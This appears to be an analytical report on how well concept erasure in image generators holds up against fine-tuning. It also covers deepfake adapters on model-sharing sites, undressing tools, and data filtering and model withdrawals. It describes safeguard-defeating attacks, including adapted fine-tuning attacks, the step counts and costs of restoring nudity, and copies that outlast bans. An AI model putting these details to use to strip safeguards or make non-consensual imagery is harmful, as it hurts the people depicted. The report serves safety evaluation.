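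Aladawi and colleagues equate stage 1 with 50 pictures, which would put stage 4 at 200, but their description of the whole range would put it at 250. Either way, PGU delayed but did not prevent the return of the golf ball that ESD-u had erased, and it had no effect with ESD-x. Aladawi and colleagues call stage 4 a floor because every setting they tried for ESD-x ended there. Van Gogh's style stayed below the threshold after PGU, but by only 1.4 percentage points, and it was still recognisable in more than a quarter of the model's pictures, so the erasure did not fully hold.

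The choice of retain concepts mattered. When they were tennis balls and footballs, which belong to the same category as golf balls but look different, the golf ball returned at stage 2 instead of stage 4. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from restricting the updates. For models erased with ESD, PGU also adds 100 steps of ESD training, and the paper compares it with no extra training, not with 100 unrestricted steps.

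Aladawi and colleagues also applied Meta-Unlearning to the ESD-u models. The golf ball never returned (its detection rate peaked at 22.5%), but Van Gogh's style returned at stage 7. They suggest that PGU suits styles, which involve many parts of the network, and that Meta-Unlearning suits objects, which fine-tuning can restore in fewer ways. One style and one object are too few to establish that pattern.

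### Keeping erasure out of stable attention heads

An attention layer consists of several "heads", each with its own weights, that contribute separate parts of the output. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes some heads much less than others. When they fine-tuned erased models, the outputs of these stable heads were also the closest to those of the original model. They reasoned that an erasure stored in such heads would not last, so they designed SHACE, an erasure method that leaves those heads unchanged.

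To find the stable heads, they fine-tuned the original model on a dog, a cat, a backpack, a toy car and a flower, using DreamBooth, adapters and Custom Diffusion, another method of teaching a model new subjects. They compared each head's eight main output directions before and after with the score

similarity = |U₀ᵀU|² / 8

where the columns of U₀ and U are the old and new directions. The score is 1 if the directions span the same space and 0 if they have nothing in common. With a single direction in place of eight, it would be the squared cosine of the angle between old and new, so a turn of 10 degrees would give 0.97 and a turn of 60 degrees 0.25. They also measured how much the strength of each head's output changed, counting a doubling and a halving as equally large. SHACE freezes the 30 heads with the best combined scores and trains the rest with an objective much like ESD's.

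In their main test, described earlier, they erased guns and then ran DreamBooth training on four dog photographs. The table gives the attack success rate before and after, first for ordinary prompts and then for adversarial ones.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.02 → 0.24 | 0.20 → 0.51 |
| ResAlign | 0.04 → 0.08 | 0.36 → 0.56 |
| SHACE | 0.00 → 0.06 | 0.10 → 0.16 |

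With ordinary prompts, SHACE and ResAlign perform almost equally. All the rates in that column are multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 prompts, so the difference between 0.06 and 0.08 would be one picture. SHACE's lead with adversarial prompts is much clearer. The dog test is not fully independent, because a dog was also among the subjects used to select the heads. But after DreamBooth training on a person or a vase, guns appeared in 4% of pictures, and the result was the same for two fine-tuning methods not used in the selection.

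The ablation, in which Li, Xiong and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, does not support their explanation.

| Frozen heads | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 → 0.34 | 0.04 → 0.44 |
| 30 most stable | 0.00 → 0.06 | 0.10 → 0.16 |
| 30 at random | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.34 → 0.42 |
| 30 least stable | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.38 |

Freezing heads made a large difference. With ordinary prompts, freezing the least stable heads worked as well as freezing the most stable, although in theory it should have forced the erasure into the wrong place. With adversarial prompts, freezing the most stable heads gave much lower rates, but most of that gap existed before any fine-tuning. Choosing the stable heads therefore seems to improve the erasure more than its persistence. Persistence may come from limiting how many weights the erasure can change.

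Freezing the stable heads also helped ordinary ESD. After the dog training, guns appeared in 10% of its pictures instead of 24%.

### Informed attackers and longer training

A defence may pass a test only because the attack is short or ignores how the defence works. Of the four groups, only Li, Gu and colleagues report fine-tuning attacks designed around their own defence. Their defence, ResAlign, tries to make the region around the released weights safe, so one attack added a reward for moving far from those weights. After 200 steps on explicit pictures, the model produced sexual content in about 24% of the test pictures, compared with 36% for the original model. A second attack began with harmless pictures and moved on to increasingly explicit ones, but the rate rose substantially only in the last stage.

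They conclude that the special attacks gain little, since ordinary fine-tuning gave similar rates. That is reassuring for users who train on harmless pictures, where the reward for moving away left the rates at about 3% and 5%. For explicit pictures, it suggests an attacker doesn't need to know about the defence, because ordinary training already restores most of what ResAlign removed. Li, Gu and colleagues doubt that perfect resistance is possible, because an attacker can teach the model the erased concept as if it were new.

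When Li, Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned SHACE for up to 600 steps on pictures that still showed the dog, guns appeared in only 8% of its output. They report no test that trained on pictures of guns, and they acknowledge that SHACE is not guaranteed to resist such training. The PGU experiments also used only unrelated pictures, and ResAlign's longest test, of 500 steps, used harmless ones. Meta-Unlearning was tested with up to 300 steps of training on explicit pictures, but not against an attack adapted to it. None of the four methods has therefore been tested against an attacker who both knows the defence and trains for much longer than its developers expected.

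Research on language models suggests what such a test might find. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) surveys fifteen defences against malicious fine-tuning and tests six of them on four models. In all 72 runs against a defended model, continuing the same harmful training made the model more harmful. In the Llama-3.1 runs with the largest learning rate, the defended models' final harmfulness scores were within 0.013 of the undefended model's. The paper concludes that current defences mostly delay malicious fine-tuning. Image generators may behave differently, but their developers also have to release the model before the attacker decides how long to train.

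### Effects on legitimate customization

Hardening would be of little use if it also stopped people from teaching the model to draw their dog or imitate their own drawing style. Li, Gu and colleagues measured how well hardened models could still learn such things, as did Li, Xiong and colleagues. Both groups used DINO, a network that scores how closely generated pictures resemble the reference photographs.

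| Subject and method | Original model | ResAlign | SHACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, DreamBooth (Li, Gu and colleagues) | 0.876 | 0.861 | — |
| Faces, SVDiff (Li, Gu and colleagues) | 0.567 | 0.551 | — |
| Dog, DreamBooth (Li, Xiong and colleagues) | 0.727 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| Person, DreamBooth (Li, Xiong and colleagues) | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.640 |
| Vase, DreamBooth (Li, Xiong and colleagues) | 0.745 | 0.743 | 0.743 |

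The losses are small, and ResAlign's largest, about 4%, is for the person. That would make sense for a method that damages the model's ability to draw naked bodies, which have much in common with clothed ones. SHACE lost almost nothing, but in this test it had erased only guns.

For Meta-Unlearning, Gao and colleagues show sample pictures from models fine-tuned on harmless subjects and observe no damage, but they give no scores. Self-destruction could be a problem for users whose pictures are harmless but close to the erased concept, such as medical illustrators or swimwear designers. The harmless training set, which contains pets, furniture, houses and trees, does not test such cases. The main PGU results cover only whether the erased concept returned.

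### What the developer and the attacker pay

PGU is the cheapest of the four methods for the developer. According to Aladawi and colleagues, it takes about 6 minutes and 12 gigabytes of memory, while Meta-Unlearning takes about 2 hours and more than 40 gigabytes. Li, Gu and colleagues measured more than 12 hours for Meta-Unlearning and 58 minutes for ResAlign, which uses 25 gigabytes on average and about 56 at its peak. Neither group explains the sixfold difference in the times for Meta-Unlearning. At $5 an hour for an A100, PGU would cost 50 cents on top of the original erasure, ResAlign about $5, and Meta-Unlearning between $10 and $60.

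Li, Xiong and colleagues do not report SHACE's total training time. They searched for stable heads using three fine-tuning methods, five subjects and several random seeds, which implies at least 30 runs of 1,000 steps each. At the speed of Liu and Zhang's DreamBooth runs, that would take about four hours. The developer must repeat this search for each new base model but not for each erased concept.

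For a few dollars, paid once, a developer can make erasure hold up better when users fine-tune the model on harmless pictures. After such training, ResAlign's rate of sexual content was between a ninth and a third of ESD's, and SHACE cut the return of guns from 24% to 6%. These users aren't trying to get past the safeguard, so they won't respond to it by training for longer.

Deliberate restoration is different because the attacker can continue training. In Gao and colleagues' test with varied explicit pictures, four of the six hardened models took at most 200 steps to reach the nudity rate that their unhardened versions had reached after 50, so hardening added at most 150 steps. At Liu and Zhang's speed, 150 steps would take about 74 seconds and cost around two cents. The hardened UCE and RECE models had not caught up after 300 steps, so their delay was longer, but nobody continued the training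 to measure it.

The 200 steps that brought ResAlign back to two thirds of the original rate would take about 100 seconds and cost two to three cents. The attacker needs no extra hardware and little extra skill, since ordinary fine-tuning works about as well as the special attacks. The cost of restoring the remaining third is unknown, because none of these experiments trained a hardened model on the erased concept until it matched the original.

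## What studies of model-sharing sites found

Restoring an erased concept in the laboratory took minutes of training, but using a downloaded adapter requires none. Model-sharing sites offer hundreds of thousands of free adapters, and several groups of researchers have counted them. Most of these adapters add a person, a character or a style to an ordinary open model and do not restore a concept that researchers had erased. The counts are therefore evidence of how easily people customise open models, but they do not measure how well concept erasure holds.

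Civitai, the largest of these sites for image models, opened in November 2022. Two years later it had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026).

### Adapters of real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted models made to produce deepfakes, which they define as realistic generated pictures of identifiable people. They first collected every model on Civitai with the tag "celebrity", which uploaders add themselves. By the end of 2024, there were 34,439 of these models, with 14,908,183 downloads in total, an average of about 433 each. Four in five also had a LoRA tag.

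Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted a woman, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Nearly half depicted film and television performers, and most of the rest depicted musicians, performers in adult films and internet personalities. The people labelled as celebrities were often not widely known. More than 1,000 of the 34,439 models had tags that referred to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

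Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names. They dropped those with few downloads and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand. They found 2,081 models meant to depict identifiable people (1,884 on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face), and 96% of these were of women. None of the model descriptions they read mentioned the person's consent.

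The share depicting real people was much higher for FLUX (29%) than for Stable Diffusion (7%), and it was about 44% among new FLUX adapters on Civitai in December 2024. The number of celebrity models had jumped in August 2024, the month FLUX came out. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the growth partly to FLUX's transformer design, which they say made adapters cheaper to train. But adapters were already common before FLUX. *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that 84% of the site's 87,042 models in December 2023 were LoRA or similar adapters. FLUX's more realistic pictures are therefore a likelier reason for the jump than cheaper training.

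Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any pictures, for ethical reasons, so they could not check how convincing or sexual the models' output was. They inferred each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. About 14.5% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy", but only 0.2% had "nude" and 0.1% "nsfw". Uploaders had a reason to be discreet, because Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on its pages but allowed models of them.

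### What it takes to make one

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins and colleagues report that training an adapter to generate images of a specific person can take as few as 20 pictures, 15 minutes and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. They did not test these figures, but took the number of pictures from model descriptions and a Civitai guide that recommends 20 to 30 for FLUX, and the time and memory from a video tutorial. Some of the most popular models used about 200 pictures.

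The figures are still plausible. Hugging Face's FLUX.1 tutorial run took 41 minutes on a 24-gigabyte card, and a shorter run could finish in 15. Renting such a card for 15 minutes would cost 19 to 25 cents at the price used earlier. The paper's conclusion that a "consumer-grade laptop" is enough is too broad, since few laptops have 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.

These are the costs of a successful run. People seldom upload their failures, and a model page does not show how many attempts came before the published version or how long its maker spent choosing and captioning pictures. The original maker may have spent anywhere from 15 minutes to several evenings on it.

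People without the skill to make an adapter can pay someone else to do it on Civitai, where users post "bounties", paid requests that others compete to fulfil. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. Adapters were the most common request (2,984 bounties), followed by finished pictures (1,475). Bounties for sexual or otherwise adult material averaged $6.00, and the others averaged $5.30. These averages are only a rough guide to the price of an adapter because they cover every kind of request and some buyers paid extra outside the system. They also include payment for a person's time as well as the computing.

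A larger trade has developed around the site. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) traced 668 models on three sites to what appears to be one commissioning business. It listed prices for 649 characters and styles and recorded 914 completed orders. Another developer, who sells adapters and pictures and advertises custom training, had received more than 3,000 payments.

Most people who want an adapter need neither the skill nor the $6, because they can download one that someone else made. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the 34,439 celebrity models, and one account had uploaded 975 of them. If a maker spends 25 cents on computing and the adapter gets the average 433 downloads, the computing costs less than a tenth of a cent per download. The makers earned little from tips, which totaled roughly $1,500 for all the celebrity models, or about four cents per model.

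Download counts don't measure how much an adapter is used, however. One person may download a file twice and never open it, while another may make thousands of pictures with a single copy. The counts also leave out adapters that their makers kept private or shared only in closed groups, where Hawkins and colleagues think the most harmful material mainly circulates.

### How much of Civitai is sexual

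Estimates of the share of Civitai models that are sexual depend on what the researchers counted. For December 2023, Wei and colleagues classed 17% of models as sexual and 24% as deepfakes based on each model's tags, but only 8.75% and 15.5% based on Civitai's own labels. The tag-based figure for deepfakes is probably too high, because the researchers treated the tags "realism" and "model" as signs of a deepfake.

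Sexual models were a minority by either measure, but they were popular. Those with Civitai's label averaged 3,843 downloads, compared with 1,156 for other models. Deepfake models averaged 582.

Sexual pictures were far more common than sexual models. About 72% of the 2.7 million pictures on the site had a tag that Wei and colleagues classed as sexual, though some of these tags refer only to revealing clothes. Of the pictures that Civitai had labelled as not safe for work, 88% came from models without that label. Most people who made such pictures therefore needed only an ordinary model from the site, not a specialised adapter.

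Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, analysed 40.6 million pictures from Civitai and found that the "not safe for work" share rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. This share covers more than pornography. Civitai sorts pictures into five levels, and in another part of their analysis Wagner and Cetinic counted everything above the mildest level, including pictures with revealing clothes or light violence. Automatic classifiers are also more likely to misjudge harmless pictures as explicit when they show women.

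Wagner and Cetinic also gave the ten most downloaded complete models one-word prompts for a picture of a woman and a picture of a man. The women were mostly nude, and the men mostly wore professional clothes. The original Stable Diffusion models showed a weaker form of the same bias. Wagner and Cetinic used only one starting noise for all the models, so the images illustrate the bias rather than measure it, but users' adaptations had clearly not made the models less likely to produce nudity.

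By January 2025, adapters made up 94% of everything on Civitai, and the site had flagged 33,804 of them, or 15.3%, as copies of a real person. That number is close to the count by Hawkins and colleagues, who used uploaders' tags instead of Civitai's flag, and two and a half times what Wei and colleagues had found using Civitai's label 13 months earlier. The share had hardly changed, so the number of models of real people had grown at about the same rate as everything else on the site.

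The most recent measurement, by Wang and colleagues, covers eight sites but uses a different selection method. They searched with 99 keywords taken from the sites' lists of forbidden content, then used a language model to review the descriptions. By the end of May 2026 they had found 23,947 models advertised for a prohibited or restricted use, counting different versions of a model and copies on other sites separately.

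| Study | Data up to | Models | Sexual | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | December 2023 | 87,042, all on Civitai | 8.75% | 15.5% |
| Wagner and Cetinic | January 2025 | 231,252, all on Civitai | — | 15.3% of adapters |
| Wang and colleagues | May 2026 | 23,947, selected by keyword on eight sites | 75.7% | 3.9% |

The researchers searched specifically for prohibited content, so the last row does not mean that three quarters of all shared models are sexual. The "prohibited" category is also broad and includes 9,065 models that imitate copyrighted characters. In a manual check, about 88% of the language model's labels were correct.

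Wang and colleagues tested whether specialised models produce more harmful pictures than the base models they are built on. They ran 34 harmful prompts through 170 specialised models and 18 base models, and an AI judge scored the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The base models averaged 3.07 and the specialised models 3.12. The specialised models scored 3.42 on prompts that matched their advertised purpose, but there is no base-model score for exactly those prompts. The base models evidently produced much of this content already. More than half of the specialised models that named a base used one of two community-made derivatives of SDXL, so their makers did not start from a model with a carefully erased concept.

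Only 45 of the 1,141 complete models in the collection still included the 2022 safety checker, and eight of those came with instructions for switching it off.

### How copies outlast a ban

In 2025, card payment processors pushed Civitai to tighten its rules. In April, the site stopped people from earning money with content that depicts real people and made such content harder to find, according to the technology news site 404 Media. In May, it lost its card processor and then banned all models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. Under similar pressure from payment companies, Tensor.Art, a similar site, announced what it called a temporary restriction on pornographic and celebrity models, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

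Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Researchers had counted only about 34,000 around the turn of the year, but people were uploading about 2,400 a month at the time, which would explain most of the difference.

Many of the files survived. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before deletion, and hundreds of users organised to copy the models elsewhere, some with software that transferred them in batches. In July 2025, a reporter used a list of deleted models from Wagner and Cetinic and found more than 5,000 of them, about a tenth of the deleted models, on Hugging Face (404 Media, *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). The copies had bland names, so a search for a celebrity would not find them. The other models may have been lost, or kept on private computers and sites where the reporter did not look.

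Hugging Face did not reply to 404 Media. When another publication sent it links to particular models that month, it removed some but left others and did not ban the most prolific uploaders, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Its policy was also unclear. Hawkins and colleagues read it as forbidding models of people who had not consented, while 404 Media found no explicit ban on them.

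Wang and colleagues found the same kind of copying a year later. Sites had copied about 41% of the 23,947 models from one another, and the developers of about another 9% had linked to copies on other sites. One archive, which has no published content rules, listed 8,318 of the models. Civitai had removed 997 of these (12%), but people could still get them through the archive. Many of the archive's files are on Hugging Face, where 424 accounts had uploaded them to 942 collections. Four fifths of those collections had no description or an empty one, which makes them hard for moderators to notice.

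The timing also suggests that the rules prompted the copying. In April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules, the archive added a large batch of these models from the site. So many uploads at once look more like bulk copying by archivists than the migration of developers that Wang and colleagues describe. Developers also kept using Civitai, adding 451 such models there in April and 446 in May.

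Civitai enforced its rules inconsistently. In August 2024 the site banned bounties for depictions of real people, but Ghosh and colleagues still found some when they wrote their paper. They identified 323 such bounties in their data, nine in ten of them for depictions of women. Civitai displays a notice on these bounties that only "work-safe" images are allowed, but the notice was missing from 10 of the 24 explicitly sexual ones.

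Finished deepfakes seem to move between sites as well. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three forums after a large deepfake site closed in May 2025, days after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against such images. They used the forums' other pornographic categories to predict how many deepfakes people would have posted otherwise. On all three forums, people posted more than predicted. On one, the rise began before the closure, so the closure cannot explain all of it. The study also covers only pictures, not model files.

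The restrictions made adapters harder to find but no harder to use. They probably discouraged people who would have used an adapter only because it was on a popular site, though nobody has measured how many such people there are. If no adapter depicting a particular person had been shared, someone would have to train one, and a site's rules do not affect training at home.

### Editing tools that need no adapter

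Image-editing models, a newer type, make even that training unnecessary. They take a photograph and a written instruction, so the user needs one picture of a person instead of 20. Hugging Face hosts many of these models as "Spaces", free web applications that run on its servers, so the user doesn't need a graphics card either.

AI Forensics, a European research organisation, investigated these tools in the summer of 2026. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports three tests, each with a different sample.

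In the first study, researchers collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each, and had a language model read the source code of those that produce pictures or video. Only 3% of these checked their output, usually with Stable Diffusion's old safety checker, and none checked the user's instructions or photographs.

In the second test, Bouchaud and Semenzin took the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces and gave each the same picture of a person with a plain request to undress the person. The request had no wording meant to get around safeguards, and the person was computer-generated, so the test did not harm anyone. Seven of the nine models complied. Press reports repeated this figure, which counts models rather than Spaces. Nine models are too few for a reliable percentage, but they were the ones visitors were most likely to encounter.

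For the third test, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week, the Spaces received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A language model classified 73% of them as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were for undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the photograph, and 6.7%, or about 50, concerned a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable public figure, so counts of celebrity adapters miss most of the people these users targeted.

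Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound, because they did not advertise their Spaces for sexual use. But it could be too high for Hugging Face as a whole. Someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, and people whose requests other tools have blocked may be more likely to try an unknown one. The researchers collected no information about users, so they cannot tell how many people sent the 1,081 requests.

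The researchers shared their findings with Hugging Face before publication and took some of its feedback into account, but their report contains no statement from the company. Hugging Face's rules already prohibit sexual content made without consent. On 30 July, two days after the report came out, US Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company how it had reviewed such tools before they became public, in a letter posted by Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). The European Parliament had approved a ban on AI systems designed to undress people. The ban was due to apply from 2 December 2026, once the member states' governments had formally adopted it.

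Because Spaces run on Hugging Face's own machines, the company could screen every picture they produce, even when a Space's creator has left out a safety filter. It could also search for Spaces that can produce offending images. In an update of 5 August, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that finds them by testing Spaces automatically.

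## Releases with filtered data and withdrawn models

Anyone who makes or uses an adapter can choose its base model, including an old one with weaker safeguards. This limits the benefit of training a new model on filtered data or withdrawing an old one. The evidence on both measures comes from actual releases, in which developers usually changed several things at once.

### The data filter of Stable Diffusion 2.0

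Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, three months after the first public version. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the developers trained it from scratch on part of LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web. Before training, they ran the pictures through a classifier that LAION had built to detect pornography. Like the first model's safety checker, this classifier works on CLIP embeddings. It scores how likely each picture is to be unsafe, from 0 to 1. The developers dropped pictures that scored above 0.1, a cut-off they described as conservative.

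Filtering the data meant training a whole new model, which is expensive. The base version took 1.4 million training steps with 2,048 images each, or about 2.9 billion images counting repeats. The model card lists 200,000 hours on A100 processors, though under a heading that still refers to version 1. "Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models", the paper that introduced ESD, gives 150,000 hours for version 2.0. At $5 an hour, training would cost $750,000 to $1 million.

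Stability AI claims only that the filter partially mitigates the problem, and in the ESD researchers' tests, version 2.0 still produced about half as many pictures with exposed body parts as version 1.4.

### What users objected to

According to Fortune (2022), users found it harder to make sexual pictures and pictures of celebrities, and the model no longer responded to requests for the style of particular artists. The best-known example was Greg Rutkowski, whose name people had been adding to prompts to get polished fantasy art.

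Many users called this censorship. A moderator of one online community, whom The Decoder quoted, argued that new tools, like an artist's brush, shouldn't be blocked from drawing anything. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, replied that users could fine-tune the model on sexual pictures themselves. He also said the company had to choose between a model that could draw children and one that could draw pornography, because releasing a model that could do both would be disastrous. He said that no critic had given a good reason for publishing such a model.

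The filter explains only some of the losses. Mostaque told The Verge that cleaning the training data had reduced the sexual content, but that the other changes came from how the model encodes and receives data. Version 2.0 replaced OpenAI's CLIP with a new text encoder, OpenCLIP. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the Importance of Negative Prompts for Good Results*, attributed the failure of the Rutkowski trick to this switch. The training data could still have included Rutkowski's pictures, even if the model no longer connected his name with them.

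The filter also made it harder for users to get good pictures of people in general. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledges that it "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Pictures of architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes had improved. A threshold of 0.1 excludes any picture that the classifier rates as even slightly likely to be unsafe, and pictures of people are more likely to get such a rating than pictures of kitchens.

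### How version 2.1 loosened the filter

Stability AI released version 2.1 within weeks of version 2.0. After users complained, it made the filter less aggressive and trained version 2.0 further on the larger set of pictures. According to model card details in Microsoft's Azure catalogue, the developers trained for another 55,000 steps with the old filter threshold of 0.1, then for 155,000 steps with a threshold of 0.98.

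The filter changed substantially between versions 2.0 and 2.1. If the classifier gave a beach photograph a score of 0.3 and a nude a score of 0.9, the version 2.0 filter would exclude both, and the version 2.1 filter would keep both. Stability AI wrote that the new setting still removed adult content and produced fewer false positives. The second claim is certainly right, but a filter that acts only when the classifier is almost sure will also miss more explicit pictures. The release notes don't include a count of how many returned to the training data.

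Version 2.1 gives a rough idea of how much training the developer needed to reverse part of its own filtering. The high-resolution model it started from had been trained for 1.69 million steps. The 155,000 steps with the looser filter were about 9% of that, though steps at high resolution take longer than those at the start of training. This training was meant to improve people, anatomy and art styles in general, so a user who wanted only one kind of content back would need far less.

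The size of this difference is not well documented. Neither the release notes nor the model card for 2.0 gives a figure for the pictures or computing that Mostaque's suggestion would require. Microsoft's catalogue offers DreamBooth fine-tuning of version 2.1 with 5 to 10 pictures of a subject, so filtered training data did not make the model hard to customise. That many pictures can teach it one dog or one face, but a whole category would probably take more. The closest controlled experiment used the art-free model, which learned a painter's style from an average of 22 paintings.

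The drop of about half in the ESD researchers' tests may not be due to filtering alone. Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, which could interpret the same test prompts differently, and a training set with far fewer people in it, clothed or not. It may also have come without a safety checker switched on, as one user reported in *Stable Diffusion v2*, a thread on the fast.ai forum, although that would not affect what the model itself can draw. To isolate the filter's effect, a developer would have to train two models that differed only in the filter's threshold, at about $750,000 each. Comparing 2.0 with 2.1 comes closer to such a test because the text encoder stayed the same, but Stability AI credits the improvement partly to more data and more training.

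### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5, the last widely used version before the strict filter, came from the New York company Runway, with funding from Stability AI. *🚩 Report : Legal issue(s)*, a public thread on the model's Hugging Face page, records that Stability AI asked for the model's removal as a leak of its intellectual property. Stability AI's lawyers later withdrew the request, and Hugging Face left the model up.

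In December 2023, Stanford researcher David Thiel published a report on child abuse images in LAION's dataset. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the report identified an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for making explicit pictures. LAION released a cleaned-up dataset in late August 2024. Thiel praised the work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" already trained on the old dataset. Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face the same week.

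Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer actively maintained. The timing suggests that the criticism played a part, and IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) raises that possibility in its title. Both explanations could be true, since a company has little reason to defend a two-year-old model it no longer maintains.

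The model was still easy to get after its removal. By 7 September, little more than a week later, a community account on Hugging Face had posted a copy, which it labelled as a deprecated legacy model. The download counter has since shown 2.36 million for that copy and 476,000 for a related model from the same account. Software also downloads models automatically, so these numbers do not measure how many people used the copy, but it was clearly in wide use.

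One user got around the withdrawal by asking a single question on a forum. aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, reported getting an error page when trying to get the model for DreamBooth training. Another user replied that the original page was gone and named a page with the same content.

Neither Runway nor Hugging Face could have recalled the copies already on people's computers. Hugging Face could have refused to host new copies, which would have pushed users towards less familiar sites. It is not known how many would have given up. 404 Media found models on Hugging Face that Civitai had banned, but a ban by one site is a poor guide to what would happen if several large sites acted together.

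### What the developer of FLUX reports

Black Forest Labs publishes more than most about what it does before releasing an open model. Its *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* page describes the steps it took for the FLUX.2 [klein] models. During safety training, outside testers tried to make intermediate versions produce sexual images of children and of people who had not consented, and the company used their findings to train the models further. A final outside test compared the finished models with competitors' models, and the company approved the release based on the results.

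Only some of the company's claims come with numbers.

| Claim by Black Forest Labs | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Filtering removed nude and pornographic pictures from FLUX.2's training data | None |
| Safety training made misuse of FLUX.2 less successful | A reduction of 77–98% from earlier versions |
| FLUX.2 resists misuse better than other open models | Less than a tenth as many violations, on nearly 4,000 prompts |
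| FLUX.1 Kontext has "very high resilience" | 21 versions tested, but no failure rate |
| Ordinary moderation stops nearly all remaining failures | None |
| FLUX.2's safeguards are harder to remove than those of other models | None |

The data filter is the hardest to judge. Stability AI named its classifier and threshold in 2022, so an outsider could apply the same filter to the public dataset and see what it removes. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) states that the company takes steps to filter out harmful and illegal content, but outsiders cannot check this because the training data is private.

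The 77–98% reduction is better evidence than a comparison between two releases because it comes from versions of the same model. If an early version failed on 50 of every 100 prompts, the finished one would fail on between 1 and about 12. But Black Forest Labs also had its testers examine the models before and after distillation, which trains a model to work in fewer steps or with fewer parameters. Distillation can also change what a model draws, so safety training may not account for the whole reduction.

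The last row of the table matters most for the cost of restoring a concept. Black Forest Labs recommends the base version of FLUX.2 [klein] 4B as ideal for fine-tuning and adapters, and the model runs on a graphics card with about 13 gigabytes of memory. Tests of ResAlign and SHACE suggest that lasting safeguards need not conflict with easy customisation. The developers of those methods also measured how much of the erased content returned, but Black Forest Labs has published nothing comparable.

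Newer models are easier to run and adapt. On 15 October 2026, Black Forest Labs announced an open model with 5.6 billion parameters (*FLUX 3 Image Klein*, 2026). It can generate images on graphics cards with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory, although training an adapter would normally take more. Two popular training tools supported adapters for it from the first day. The company presents the smaller size as an advantage for customers who want to adapt the model cheaply, and an attacker would benefit in the same way.

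### The argument from substitution

Someone who wants a prohibited image seldom cares which model generates it. If an unfiltered model of similar quality is free to download, that person has no reason to restore an erased concept in a protected one. The minutes and cents that restoration takes in laboratory tests then overstate how hard it is to get the image.

Let R be the cost of restoring the concept, D the cost of finding and downloading an unprotected model, and Q the most that the user would pay to get the protected model's pictures instead of the unprotected model's. Then

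cost added by the safeguard = the smaller of R and D + Q

Suppose restoring an erased concept costs a user 50 cents, but another model that can already produce it is free to download and equally good. The erasure then adds nothing to the user's cost, even if the developer hardens it so that restoring the concept costs $50. If the protected model's pictures are worth $10 more to the user, the same hardening raises the added cost from 50 cents to $10, at which point the user switches to the other model. Better erasure is therefore worthwhile only until restoring the concept costs as much as the quality gap is worth.

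Experiments on erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 all fall into the first case, because the original is public. Stable Diffusion 2.0 came close to this case, because its predecessors were free, generated images of people more easily and were trained on more nudity. The Stanford report named an older version as the most popular model for explicit pictures more than a year after 2.0 came out, which fits the argument. But users had other reasons to stay with the older models, such as being used to their prompts and finding that artist names no longer worked in 2.0.

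Developers use a version of the same argument. Black Forest Labs had its outside testers run their prompts on competitors' models to estimate the "marginal risk" of its own release, the risk it adds to what people can already do. If other open models fail ten times as often, releasing one that rarely fails adds little risk. This is a fair way to judge a single release, but as a general standard it makes the most permissive popular model the baseline for everyone else. The argument also implies that FLUX.2's safeguards do little to stop a determined user, who can switch to a competitor's model that failed more often.

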